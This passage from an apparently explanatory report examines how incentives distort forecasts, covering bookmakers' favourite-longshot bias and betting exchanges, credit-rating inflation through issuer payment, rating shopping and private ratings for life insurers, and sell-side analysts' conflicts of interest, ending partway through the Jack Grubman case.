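If this explanation is right, the bias should disappear where customers are sensitive to price. Professional gamblers on soccer favour the Asian handicap market, in which the bookmaker deducts goals from the stronger team's score before settling the bets. Bookmakers there compete for large bets at low margins. Hegarty and Whelan compared this market with the ordinary one on the same matches. In the ordinary market, bets with about a 26 per cent chance of winning lost 9.4 per cent of the stake, and bets with about a 48 per cent chance lost 6.1 per cent. In the handicap market the corresponding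 losses were 3.5 and 4.1 per cent, so the longshots did slightly better.

Other explanations start with customers' psychology. Some gamblers may enjoy the risk of a longshot, and others may overestimate small probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers tested both ideas on racetrack data and found more support for misjudged probabilities. Either tendency could also make customers less sensitive to longshot odds, so both explanations are partly compatible with Hegarty and Whelan's account.

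Draws help show whether bookmakers are exploiting bettors' disagreement or their taste for risk. When two teams are evenly matched, supporters disagree about which will win but largely agree about the chance of a draw. A bookmaker that exploits disagreement should therefore take a smaller margin on the draw, while one that exploits a taste for risk has no reason to. In his lecture slides *Applications of the Monopoly Model* (2026), Whelan reports that draws often had very low loss rates across 151,683 matches, as the disagreement model predicts.

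Bookmakers may also shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves from people with inside information, an explanation economists often draw from a 1991 model by Hyun Song Shin. Whelan points out that Shin's formula gives the same bias however many insiders there are. With more realistic assumptions about the other bettors, insiders add only slightly to the bias.

### How accurate the odds remain

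The distortion is small in absolute terms. In the soccer data, the usual conversion gave the least likely tenth of bets an average chance of 14 per cent, while their payouts imply that about 12 per cent won. For the most likely tenth, the forecast was 63 per cent and the result about 66. Someone who only wants to know the likely winner can ignore errors of this size, but they matter to someone betting on longshots, because two points is a large part of a 14 per cent chance.

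Levitt found little evidence that any of the 285 contestants betting on football could systematically beat the bookmaker. Their results resembled coin tosses, and a bettor's record up to any point in the season did not predict their later results. The bookmaker could shade its forecasts because, before shading, they were at least as good as its customers'.

The errors are also predictable, so a careful reader can correct for them or take the forecast from a more competitive market. Hegarty and Whelan found that probabilities from Asian handicap odds matched the results with no systematic error.

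### Markets in which the operator sets no price

A betting exchange matches people who want opposite sides of a bet. One customer offers odds, another accepts them, and the exchange holds both stakes until the result. Betfair, the largest, takes a commission of about 2 per cent of winnings, so it earns money from trading whatever the odds are.

Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, tested the last prices before kick-off in 200,622 soccer matches on Betfair and found no significant bias. The probabilities implied by the prices for each match added up to almost exactly 1. In a slightly smaller sample, people who accepted other customers' offers still lost 2.5 per cent on average after commission, while those who made the offers gained 0.6 per cent. Whelan also cites a study of 5,478 matches in which Betfair's odds predicted results more accurately than bookmakers' did.

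During the matches, however, a strong favourite-longshot bias appeared. Near the end of a match, people who accepted odds on the least likely outcomes lost about 70 per cent of their stakes. Betfair did not set those odds, so its interests cannot explain the bias. Whelan suggests that people watching a match make hasty judgements and expect too many late comebacks.

Prediction markets use similar trading to forecast elections, economic figures and, more recently, progress in AI. The oldest modern one, at the University of Iowa, predicted the vote shares in the 1988 US presidential election better than the polls, and Whelan cites later studies that also found such markets accurate. Their accuracy depends partly on the cost of trading. *Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019) cites research in which prediction markets overpriced longshots when betting against them was expensive,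 and priced them correctly or nearly so when it was not.

Green and colleagues studied American racetracks, which publish a forecast but don't set prices. A track pools the bets on a race, takes a fee, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner, so the bets alone determine the payouts. Each morning the track also publishes a prediction of the final odds, called the morning line, which at many tracks overstates longshots' chances. Horses with a morning line of 30 to 1 had final odds averaging more than 50 to 1.

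Green and colleagues argue that tracks profit from this error in the morning line. Trusting bettors put too much money on longshots, which leaves the favourites underpriced. Professionals then bet on the favourites shortly before the race, and the track collects a fee on those bets too. The researchers estimate that a skewed morning line raises a track's income by as much as 25 per cent. They assume that some bettors believe whatever the track publishes, because bettors who knew about the skew would correct for it, as the audience does in Crawford and Sobel's model.

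The differences between tracks support this account. The final odds showed no favourite-longshot bias at tracks where the morning line was well calibrated, and they were badly skewed at tracks where the morning line was. A general love of risk would produce this pattern only if gamblers' tastes happened to vary from track to track in the same way. The tracks' intentions are less clear. Some tracks publish accurate lines, so accuracy is possible, but an oddsmaker who avoids extreme numbers out of caution would produce the same skew without meaning to mislead anyone.

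## How payment by the borrower affects credit ratings

A credit rating agency normally pays nothing when a borrower it rated highly defaults, unlike a bookmaker, which has to pay out at its own odds when it misjudges a match. The agency mainly risks its reputation, so its incentive to be accurate depends largely on whose good opinion it needs.

### What a rating means

S&P's credit ratings run from AAA, the best grade, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and so on down to D, for a borrower in default. Plus and minus signs split most grades into smaller steps called notches, so BBB is one notch above BBB−. Debt rated BBB− or better is called investment grade, and anything lower is called high-yield.

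Borrowers rated one notch apart can have quite different risks of default. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) quotes S&P's historical three-year default rates of 0.51 per cent for BBB and 1.17 per cent for BBB−. Because both rates are low, it takes hundreds of ratings to tell whether an agency has been generous or just unlucky.

Credit rating agencies say that a grade means about the same thing for every kind of debt. Goff (2011) reports in *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* that S&P's president wrote in 2011 that the agency's symbols should express roughly the same opinion whether the borrower was a Canadian mining company or an Illinois school district. A rating does not state a probability, so researchers cannot give it a Brier score, but they can test the agencies' claim by comparing default rates among different kinds of debt with the same grade.

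Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors in printed manuals. In the 1970s they moved to an arrangement called issuer-pays, in which the borrower pays the agency that rates its debt and everybody else sees the rating free. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) gives two main reasons for the change. Photocopiers let investors share a manual without buying it, and after the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, borrowers became keener to have a rating as evidence that their debt was sound.

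The fees vary by type of debt. Goff reports that in 2011 Moody's charged about $250,000 to rate a $500 million corporate bond, while the state of Tennessee would have paid $115,000 for a bond of that size. Before the 2008 crisis, S&P charged as much as $750,000 to rate a complex package of loans.

### Why buyers want ratings they doubt

In the models of exaggeration described earlier, an audience that understands the forecaster's incentives discounts the forecast. But regulators have written credit ratings into their rules without any such discount.

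American life insurers, for example, must hold capital against each bond they own, and the amount depends on the bond's rating. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* puts the requirement for a $100 million bond at about $1.5 million if the rating is BBB and more than twice that if it is BB+. Suppose an insurer is sure that a bond rated BBB deserves only BB+. It can demand the interest rate of a BB+ bond while holding only the capital required for a BBB one, so it prefers the inflated rating to an accurate one.

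Bae and colleagues describe a study by Kisgen and Strahan that isolates this effect. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added DBRS, a Canadian agency, to the list of agencies whose ratings count for regulatory purposes. Among borrowers that DBRS had already rated, borrowing costs then fell for those it had rated higher than Moody's and S&P had, especially around the boundary of investment grade. Costs did not change for those it had rated the same or lower. If investors had simply come to trust DBRS more, its low ratings should have affected borrowing costs too.

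### Rating shopping

Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a rating and using the most favourable one. It can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose three agencies rate a bond independently, and each is equally likely to be one notch too high or one notch too low. The best of the three ratings is too low only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is one notch too high, so on average it is too high by 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75 notches. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch, the best rating is too high by an average of 0.85 notches with three agencies, 0.56 with two, and 1.16 with five.

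The bias in this example comes from the borrower's choice. There is no distortion in the sense used so far, because each agency publishes its best estimate or would have if chosen.

Shopping inflates ratings most when agencies disagree. Doubling the size of the agencies' errors doubles the excess to 1.7 notches, but if all the agencies make the same error, the borrower has no higher rating to choose. Bae and colleagues cite a model by Skreta and Veldkamp that predicts, for this reason, that shopping will be worst for complicated securities.

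An investor who knew that the borrower had approached three agencies could subtract 0.85 notches from the published rating. But investors often don't know whether other ratings exist, just as buyers may not know whether a firm that discloses nothing has a test result to hide. Sangiorgi and Spatt showed that this uncertainty can inflate ratings even if investors are fully rational.

There are well-known examples of borrowers shopping for a favorable rating. In 2010 the property investment firm Redwood Trust approached S&P and Moody's about a new mortgage bond. S&P expressed reservations about parts of the deal, and Redwood sold more than $200 million of the bonds with an AAA rating from Moody's. It is much harder to say how common shopping is, because researchers cannot see the ratings that borrowers drop. This is probably why Bae and colleagues consider the statistical evidence of shopping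 weak.

### Catering in the mortgage boom

An agency is catering when it changes its own judgement to win or keep business. Much of the evidence comes from structured products, which pool mortgages or other debts and divide the income into slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, which protects the slices above it. Banks that assemble these products want the AAA slice to be as large as possible, because it is easy to sell.

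Griffin and Tang compared the share of each such deal that a major agency rated AAA with the share that its own risk model implied. Bae and colleagues report that the correlation between the two was only 0.49 and that upward adjustments were common. An agency may have good reasons to overrule its model, so this does not prove that it was catering to issuers. A 2012 study by He and colleagues links ratings more closely to the amount of business an issuer brings. Between 2000 and 2006, large issuers of mortgage securities got AAA ratings for a greater share of their deals than small issuers did, and the prices of those securities later fell further.

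*Credit ratings across asset classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) used Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 to test the agencies' claim that a grade means the same thing for every type of debt. The table shows the results for A-rated debt, taken from a summary in the Review of Finance. The default rates cover five years, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. The accuracy ratio measures how well the whole range of grades sorted good debt from bad, and random grades would score zero.

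| Type of debt | Default rate of A-rated debt | Accuracy ratio, all grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | 0% | 0.36 |
| Municipal (sample only) | 0% | 0.44 |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured products | 26.97% | 0.16 |

(Goff's report on a 2011 draft gives 1.8 per cent for corporate bonds and 27.2 per cent for structured products.)

The same grade meant different levels of risk for different types of debt. Cornaggia and colleagues argue that Moody's gave its most generous ratings to the types of debt that earned it the most. In 2005 its revenue from rating structured products was 2.5 times its revenue from rating corporate bonds.

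Moody's objected that the study relied too heavily on American housing securities during the financial crisis. The objection is serious because thousands of mortgage securities failed for the same reason, a nationwide fall in house prices. An agency that sincerely thought such a fall very unlikely would have produced a similar record. The researchers controlled for when each bond was issued, and they also found differences, though smaller ones, outside the crisis years. In their published abstract, they attribute the results partly to agencies' incentives and partly to differences in the underlying risks.

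They also doubt that shopping explains the pattern. Municipal and sovereign debt is hard to assess, which should encourage shopping, yet Moody's did not overrate it. This argument is weaker for sovereigns, because Moody's and S&P rate France, Germany and some other countries without charging them, and a government that did not order its rating cannot shop for a better one.

### Agencies that sell other services to the borrower

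A cleaner test compares ratings of the same borrower by agencies with different interests. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) make this comparison using data from India, where a 2010 rule made agencies disclose which rated companies also bought other services from them, such as risk management advice. The data cover 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, of which 473 bought such services at some point.

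When several agencies rated the same company in the same year, an agency that also sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher on average than the others did. The comparison adjusted for some agencies being more lenient in general. Companies that paid more for the services tended to get higher ratings.

Paying companies, which received higher ratings, defaulted more often than other companies with the same grade. Their default rate over the following year was about one percentage point higher, when the average for all companies was 3.8 per cent. The gap was about 12 points for high-yield companies, but that figure is based on fewer than 50 observations of paying companies. These results count against the explanation that agencies gave higher ratings because they worked closely with the companies and learned that they were safer than they looked.

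Near the grades that matter for regulation and contracts, the difference in ratings rose to about one notch. The threshold model would predict this, because a borrower gains most from a better rating there. But Baghai and Becker urge caution, because they selected these cases by the ratings themselves. If one agency's rating is just below an important line, another agency's rating is likely to be higher for that reason alone.

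Causation could also run the other way, since a company might give its consulting work to the agency that already thinks best of it. Payments in the previous year predicted ratings at least as well as current payments did, which is consistent with the money coming first, but lasting relationships would produce the same pattern. Baghai and Becker also mention that companies may learn from the consultants how to game the agency's model, in which case the inflated rating would be an honest mistake by the agency.

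### Investor-paid agencies and new competitors

S&P began charging companies for bond ratings in 1974, when Moody's already did. Jiang and colleagues, whose study Bae and colleagues review, compared the two agencies' ratings before and after the change. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before it and about the same afterwards. S&P's ratings rose most for weaker bonds and for large, frequent borrowers, who had the most future fees to offer. A change in the economy should have affected Moody's ratings as well, so this is fairly good evidence that payment mattered, though it doesn't show which set of ratings was more accurate.

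Strobl and Xia compared S&P's ratings from 1999 to 2009 with those of Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. S&P was more generous where it had more business to gain or lose, for example with companies that had a lot of short-term debt to replace or had recently appointed new executives. The effect averaged a fifth of a notch.

A new competitor can improve ratings or make them worse. Xia found that when Egan-Jones, which investors pay, started to cover a company, S&P's rating of it tended to fall and to respond more to market measures of risk. Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which charges borrowers, as the third major agency between 1995 and 2006. Business Today's *Rating agencies want to diversify* quotes their conclusion that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose while "the ability of ratings to predict default deteriorated".

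Bae and colleagues challenged that result in 2015. They argued that Fitch might have grown fastest in industries whose companies had higher ratings for unrelated reasons. When they controlled for unobserved differences between industries, the link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings disappeared. In a later review, Bae calls the question open for corporate bonds. In insurance, a new competitor had the opposite effect from the one Becker and Milbourn describe. A.M. Best had been the only agency rating insurers until S&P entered with stricter standards, and the stronger insurers in each of Best's grades chose to get a second rating from S&P.

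### Where reputation restrains agencies

Rating agencies argue that inflated ratings would ruin them, because nobody pays for a rating that investors ignore. Covitz and Harrison tested this argument on about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. If an agency delayed a downgrade to please a client, investors would hear the bad news and sell in the meantime, so the bond's price would fall well before the rating did. If agencies favoured their most valuable clients, the fall before the downgrade should be greatest for large borrowers and for those about to lose investment grade. Covitz and Harrison found it was smaller for both groups, which suggests that agencies downgraded borrowers faster when more people were following them.

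This fits the effects found in corporate ratings, which are modest but not zero. Most estimates are well under one notch. Mählmann found that companies with an 11-year relationship with an agency had ratings about 0.6 notches higher than similar companies in their first year, with no sign of better credit quality.

Reputation gave much weaker protection in structured products. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency loses little business by annoying one of them. But a few investment banks brought most of the structured deals, and each could take a whole series of them to another agency. In Frenkel's model, an agency in that position may want two reputations, one among investors for accuracy and another among banks for leniency. The investors' opinion also matters less during a boom, when few borrowers default and wrong ratings go unnoticed.

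### Reforms after 2008

In April 2009 the SEC barred agencies from rating products they had helped design. Baghai and Becker doubt that this changed much, because forbidden advice is hard to separate from the ordinary feedback an agency gives while it works on a rating.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to replace the credit ratings in their rules with another standard, but did not specify one. Replacing them would reduce the demand for inflated ratings. The international Basel III rules for banks and the capital rules for American insurers still relied on ratings.

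The Act also exposed agencies to heavier legal penalties. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found no evidence that the Act made corporate ratings more accurate. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. It seems that fear of blame may lead an agency to rate borrowers too low. But DeHaan (2017) found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis than before it, so the evidence on this period is mixed.

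Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a more radical change, in which a new board would choose the agency that gave each structured product its first rating. This would stop banks from shopping for favorable ratings and agencies from winning future deals by being lenient. The Senate passed the proposal in May 2010, but the final Act only required the SEC to study the problem before deciding on a system. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following May, but it did not create the board. The idea was therefore never tried on credit ratings, though researchers have tested a similar one on pollution auditors in India.

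Money and Banking argues instead for disclosing rating agencies' other income. A company has only one auditor, but its debt can have several ratings, so investors who know about an agency's other income can discount its rating and look at the others. This may help, but the bias Baghai and Becker measured in India arose under such a rule. Disclosure also helps little if the buyer wants the rating to be too high.

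### Private ratings and life insurers

Buyers of this kind have become important in private credit, which is lending by funds and insurers outside the public bond markets. Much of this debt has a private letter rating, which the agency shows only to the parties involved. The Royal Gazette reports that American life insurers held about $481 billion of privately rated assets at the end of 2025, or 12 per cent of their rated credit, up from less than 2 per cent in 2018. According to Institutional Investor, specialised agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, while the three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000.

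A change in the capital rules seems to have encouraged insurers to buy privately rated bonds. Until 2021 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state regulation, sorted bonds into six categories. An insurer held 0.39 per cent of a bond's value as capital whether the bond was AAA or A−, so it had a reason to buy the riskiest bonds in each category. The new system has twenty categories, with charges of 0.16 per cent for AAA and 1.02 per cent for A−. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers whose charges rose most then bought more privately rated bonds, particularly if they were short of capital. Insurers say they use private ratings to protect confidential information, but that would not explain why the insurers with the largest increases bought more.

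Gschossmann and colleagues also compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter. After allowing for features such as maturity, the privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower. When they corrected for this difference, about half of the apparent fall in risk after the reform disappeared.

Drexler and Polacek, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that between 2020 and 2025, privately rated bonds were about half a percentage point more likely to default than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, a gap equal to roughly one notch on the rating scale. Among the safer half of bonds, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, or about three notches. These estimates are rough because the sample contains only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds.

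Investors demanded more interest for the extra risk of privately rated bonds, but the capital rules did not account for that risk. These bonds paid about 1.26 percentage points more than comparable public ones, and when Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid similar interest, almost all of the difference in defaults disappeared. Some of the extra interest compensates buyers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so not all of it reflects inflated ratings.

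According to Drexler and Polacek, the investor pays for private letter ratings, which complicates the lesson of the older comparisons. Investors paid Egan-Jones for warnings about risk, but an insurer that pays for a private letter rating may want lower capital charges, which would give the agency much the same incentive as payment by a borrower.

Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School reached a similar conclusion in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026). According to The Royal Gazette, they found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade, and that the private ratings were inflated by two to three notches. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) published a rebuttal for KBRA, one of the three agencies that issue most of the private ratings insurers use. They object that the study counts accounting write-downs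 instead of defaults and treats small and large losses alike. They add that its strongest results concern high-yield debt, about a tenth of the privately rated total, and that the extra capital it calls for is about half of one per cent of what the industry holds.

KBRA has an obvious interest in the matter, but the point about high-yield debt deserves attention because Drexler and Polacek found the opposite. In their data, the problem lies in the safer grades, and high-yield bonds defaulted at about the same rate whether their ratings were private or public. The two studies may disagree because they measure loss differently. Drexler and Polacek count a bond as defaulted when an insurer reports it in the NAIC's lowest category. That category usually follows from the rating, so an agency that was slow to downgrade would hide some of its failures. The Columbia researchers did find that agencies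 downgraded privately rated bonds less often.

The NAIC compared private ratings of 109 securities with the grades its staff had given them earlier. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, 3.01 at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Insurers had little reason to replace the staff's grade with a worse one, so ratings shopping could account for part of the gap. The NAIC withdrew its report in 2025 after complaints from the industry.

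Reputation still restrains agencies somewhat. A fund manager told Alternative Credit Investor (*Insurers and private credit*, 2025) that some insurers now refuse to use the smaller agencies because of the scrutiny. The NAIC has also required insurers to submit the reasoning behind each private rating. Since January 2026 it has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. Most estimates of the average inflation are between one and three notches, so a typical inflated rating would stand. An agency that wants to please an insurer can be up to three notches too generous without exceeding the limit.

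## How a bank's other business affects its analysts' forecasts

Rating agencies charge for their ratings, but banks have traditionally given clients share research without billing for it separately. A bank therefore makes money from a sell-side analyst's work through its brokers, who earn commissions when clients trade, or its investment bankers, who earn fees for selling companies' new shares and arranging mergers.

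Analysts publish three main kinds of opinion about a company. A recommendation is advice to investors on whether to own the shares, usually given on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". An earnings forecast predicts the company's profit per share for the coming quarter or year, and investors can soon check it against the profit the company announces. A long-term growth forecast predicts how fast profits will grow over several years.

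### Bankers, brokers and company managers

A company hires a bank as underwriter to sell its shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, report surveys of executives whose companies had held IPOs. About 75 per cent said the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing the lead underwriter. Analysts who helped win such business could expect bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992 on an internal Morgan Stanley memo that described a firm-wide policy: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

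Trading commissions also give analysts a reason to be optimistic. Anyone with money can act on a "buy" recommendation, but few people act on a "sell" unless they already own the shares. Womack found in earlier research that a new "buy" typically raised the share price by 3 per cent on the day and doubled the trading volume. But the link between these trades and any one analyst's pay is loose, because large investors often take an idea from one firm and trade through another.

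Company managers can pressure analysts directly, because analysts rely on them for information. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) cites research on managers who complained about low ratings and froze out the analysts responsible. Fund managers who already hold a company's shares also press for favourable recommendations.

Wanting a good reputation with large investors gives analysts a reason to forecast accurately despite their bank's other business interests. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks more than 750 money managers and institutions to rank analysts, and banks use the results to set pay. But only two of the poll's four categories, stock picking and earnings estimates, directly concern accuracy. The other two are written reports and overall service.

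It is unclear whether optimism wins banking business. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite two studies in which favourable recommendations did not. Analysts still face pressure to be optimistic, because their bank may fear that an unfavourable recommendation would rule it out, even if a favourable one gives it no advantage over rivals that are equally favourable.

### Recommendations on the bank's own clients

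Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. At the time, underwriters had to wait 25 days after an IPO before commenting on the company's value, and other analysts usually waited too. In the month after this quiet period, analysts at the lead underwriters issued 50 per cent more "buy" recommendations on these companies than analysts at other firms.

An underwriter's analysts may know more about a company than rival analysts do, because the bank examined the company closely before selling its shares. If so, the share price should rise more when the underwriter's analysts recommend the shares than when rivals do, and the shares should do better afterwards.

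Michaely and Womack found that after an IPO, share prices rose by 2.7 per cent when an underwriter's analyst recommended the shares and by 4.4 per cent when another analyst did. Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice, but not by enough. Over the two years from the IPO, the shares that underwriters recommended did worse than those recommended by other analysts by more than 50 percentage points.

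That last figure overstates what an investor lost by following the advice, because it is measured from the IPO rather than from the recommendation. Shares recommended by their underwriters had typically been falling for the previous 30 days, while shares recommended by other analysts had been rising. This timing is revealing because a company has the most use for a favourable recommendation when its shares are falling. Michaely and Womack also found that the shares recommended by underwriters performed worse than the others after the recommendation date.

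At 12 of 14 brokerage firms, recommendations on other banks' clients did better than recommendations on the firm's own clients, so incompetent banks do not explain the difference.

But the analysts may still have believed what they wrote. A bank is more likely to underwrite a company that its own analyst admires, and a company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it. Either way, the bank that gets the business will tend to be one that has overrated the company, even if its analyst's "buy" was sincere.

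### Comparing what analysts tell two audiences

Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for a pattern that sincere optimism would not produce. An analyst who sincerely thinks more highly of a company than other analysts do should recommend its shares and also forecast higher profits. But an analyst who is optimistic for strategic reasons has a reason to treat recommendations and forecasts differently, because they influence different people.

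A study of trades on the New York Stock Exchange between 1993 and 2002 found that large investors discounted analysts' recommendations, especially those from underwriters' analysts, and small investors did not. The study attributed trades of up to $20,000 to small investors and trades above $50,000 to large ones. Small investors also tended to buy after an analyst either raised or cut an earnings forecast, while large investors bought after increases and sold after cuts.

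An inflated recommendation brings in orders from small investors and does little harm to the analyst's reputation with large investors, who correct for it. An inflated earnings forecast harms that reputation without bringing in extra orders from small investors. Company managers strengthen the incentive to inflate recommendations rather than forecasts, because they like favourable recommendations but, shortly before an earnings announcement, prefer a low forecast that they can beat.

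In their 2014 revision, Malmendier and Shanthikumar used recommendations and forecasts from 1994 to 2008. They counted an analyst as affiliated with a company if the analyst's bank had helped underwrite the company's IPO in the past five years or a later share sale in the past two. Affiliated analysts rated 63 per cent of shares "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 54 per cent for other analysts, but their forecasts of annual earnings were no higher and perhaps slightly lower. They also kept a "strong buy" in place about 40 days longer, but updated their earnings forecasts just as quickly.

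Averages like these could reflect differences between the analysts or the companies. The main test therefore paired a recommendation with an earnings forecast that the same analyst issued for the same company on the same day, in the 80 days before the company announced its annual profit. It included only analysts who were affiliated with some companies but not others. The researchers measured optimism as the gap between an analyst's figure and the average of all analysts' figures.

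When analysts were unaffiliated, more optimistic recommendations came with slightly more optimistic forecasts, though the link was weak enough to be chance, but when analysts were affiliated, they came with more pessimistic forecasts. The second pattern is hard to explain if the analysts sincerely overrated the companies.

Affiliated analysts' long-term growth forecasts were lower than those of other analysts, which is evidence against the possibility that they expected a poor year followed by fast growth. Malmendier and Shanthikumar explain in a 2009 version of the paper that the test is one-sided. A negative link between the two kinds of optimism is a sign of strategy, but a positive link doesn't rule strategy out, because an analyst's real opinion of the company might outweigh the distortion.

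The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. If affiliation had no effect, a difference this large in the predicted direction would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Counting equally large differences in either direction, as most studies do, would double that figure to about 8 per cent, above the conventional limit of 5 per cent. A calculation that also allows for forecasts made on the same date gave stronger results.

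Their estimate of the prevalence of strategic distortion deserves more caution. They put each analyst's forecast optimism and recommendation optimism on similar scales, subtracted the first from the second, and treated any positive result as strategic. By this measure, 56 per cent of the pairs were strategic. But if the two kinds of optimism differed only at random, about half the results would be positive anyway. The 2009 version, using two measures, gave estimates from 44 to 76 per cent for unaffiliated analysts.

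If an analyst's last pair of opinions on a company counted as strategic, the next pair on that company had a 62 per cent chance of being strategic too, compared with 49 per cent if the last pair was not. The figures were almost the same for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, which suggests that underwriting is not the only motive. Trading commissions are an obvious candidate for another, because every broker earns them. When the next pair was about a different company, the chances were 55 and 51 per cent, so the habit seems to depend more on an analyst's dealings with a particular company than on the analyst's character.

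The test needs only a forecaster who addresses two audiences with different wishes, so it could also apply to AI developers' test results.

### Forecasts that companies can beat

Suppose an analyst expects a company to earn $1.00 a share but publishes a forecast of 97 cents. If the company then earns 99 cents, its managers can say it beat the forecast, even though it earned less than the analyst expected. The analyst has pleased them while only slightly hurting his or her record for accuracy, because the published forecast was off by two cents and an honest one would have been off by one.

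Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2007), in *Analysts' Conflict of Interest and Biases in Earnings Forecasts*, argue that the boom in shares and investment banking during the 1990s gave analysts more reason to adjust their forecasts so that potential banking clients would not miss them. They found changes in the distribution of earnings surprises, in the market's response to them, and in how predictable it was that a company would meet or beat its forecast. The changes were larger among fast-growing companies and those with an unbroken run of meeting or beating forecasts, and smaller in markets outside the United States.

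These patterns fit the theory, but they do not separate the analysts' behavior from the companies'. A company can also beat its forecast by adjusting its accounts to raise its reported profit, and companies with more to gain from a good headline have more reason to do so.

Evidence on individual analysts is mixed. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite a study by Baik and Yi in which companies met or beat affiliated analysts' forecasts more often than unaffiliated analysts' forecasts. In their own data, affiliated analysts seemed more likely to forecast too high at the start of the year and too low at the end, but most of that difference disappeared when they compared similar analysts and companies.

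An analyst who wants to please a company may make a more favorable recommendation but a lower earnings forecast. If analysts do this, anyone who tests only for excessive optimism will miss the bias in their earnings forecasts.

### Near and distant forecasts

Anyone can check an earnings forecast for the current quarter within weeks, but a long-term growth forecast can't be checked for years, and by then the analyst may have changed jobs. In the simple model of exaggeration, the distortion is k/(2w), where w is the penalty for error. This penalty is much smaller for the long-term forecast, so the distortion should be larger.

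*Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (Agrawal and Chen, 2012) tested whether a firm's other business affects its analysts' forecasts, using data on how much of each firm's income came from investment banking, brokerage and other business. A firm that depends heavily on investment banking or brokerage has a stronger conflict of interest. After controlling for factors such as the age of the forecast and the analyst's workload, Agrawal and Chen found that the size of the conflict was not related to the accuracy or bias of quarterly earnings forecasts. But long-term growth forecasts were more optimistic at firms that depended more on brokerage.

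They conclude that concern for reputation keeps analysts honest about the near future but not the distant one. A gap between one analyst's near and distant forecasts would be weak evidence of this, because honest people may also be more optimistic about distant events, where nothing has yet corrected them. Comparing firms is more informative, because there is no obvious reason for sincere optimism to grow with a firm's brokerage income, although brokerage firms might hire more optimistic people.

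The finding about brokerage also fits Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, in which analysts with an underwriting connection did not issue higher growth forecasts. But Michaely and Womack cite work by Dechow, Hutton and Sloan, who concluded that underwriters' analysts were significantly more optimistic in their earnings estimates than unaffiliated analysts. The evidence that long-range forecasts leave room for distortion is therefore stronger than the evidence that investment banking causes the distortion.

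Quick checking of forecasts exposes large errors, but an analyst who trims a forecast by a cent or two so that the company can beat it will still look accurate.

### Whether large investors keep analysts honest

Pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions choose which brokers receive their commissions, and they vote in the polls that help set analysts' pay. An analyst therefore has more to lose by misleading them than by misleading a small investor. According to Malmendier and Shanthikumar, Ljungqvist and colleagues found in a 2007 study that where institutions owned more of a company, analysts' recommendations were less optimistic relative to the consensus and their earnings forecasts were more accurate.

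In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's test, however, neither institutional ownership nor a high rank in the *Institutional Investor* poll reliably reduced the gap between analysts' recommendations and their forecasts. This is compatible with the earlier finding of restraint if institutions tend to own companies that are easier to assess, or if their presence moderates recommendations without changing the incentive to treat two audiences differently.

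Large investors may also need honest public advice less than the theory assumes. They already discount recommendations, and the votes that Hirshleifer and colleagues studied suggest that some fund managers reward analysts for giving a franker opinion in private. An institution that hears this franker opinion has little reason to punish an analyst for publishing a misleading report.

### Jack Grubman's public and private opinions

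Jack Grubman covered telecommunications companies at Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. Researchers usually have to infer an analyst's real opinion, but regulators could read Grubman's in his emails. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against him, Salomon earned more than $790 million in investment banking fees from companies he covered between 1999 and 2001. His pay from 1999 until he left in August 2002, including severance, exceeded $67.5 million.

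On 21 February 2001 the firm published a note that repeated Grubman's "buy" recommendation on Focal Communications, an unprofitable telephone company and a banking client. The note set a target price of $30 for shares that were trading at $15.50. Focal complained about the note, and Grubman told two investment bankers the same day that the proper rating was "underperform", three steps lower on the firm's five-point scale. He called the company a "pig". An institutional investor also asked that day whether Focal's shares were worth betting against, and an analyst on Grubman's team said they definitely were.

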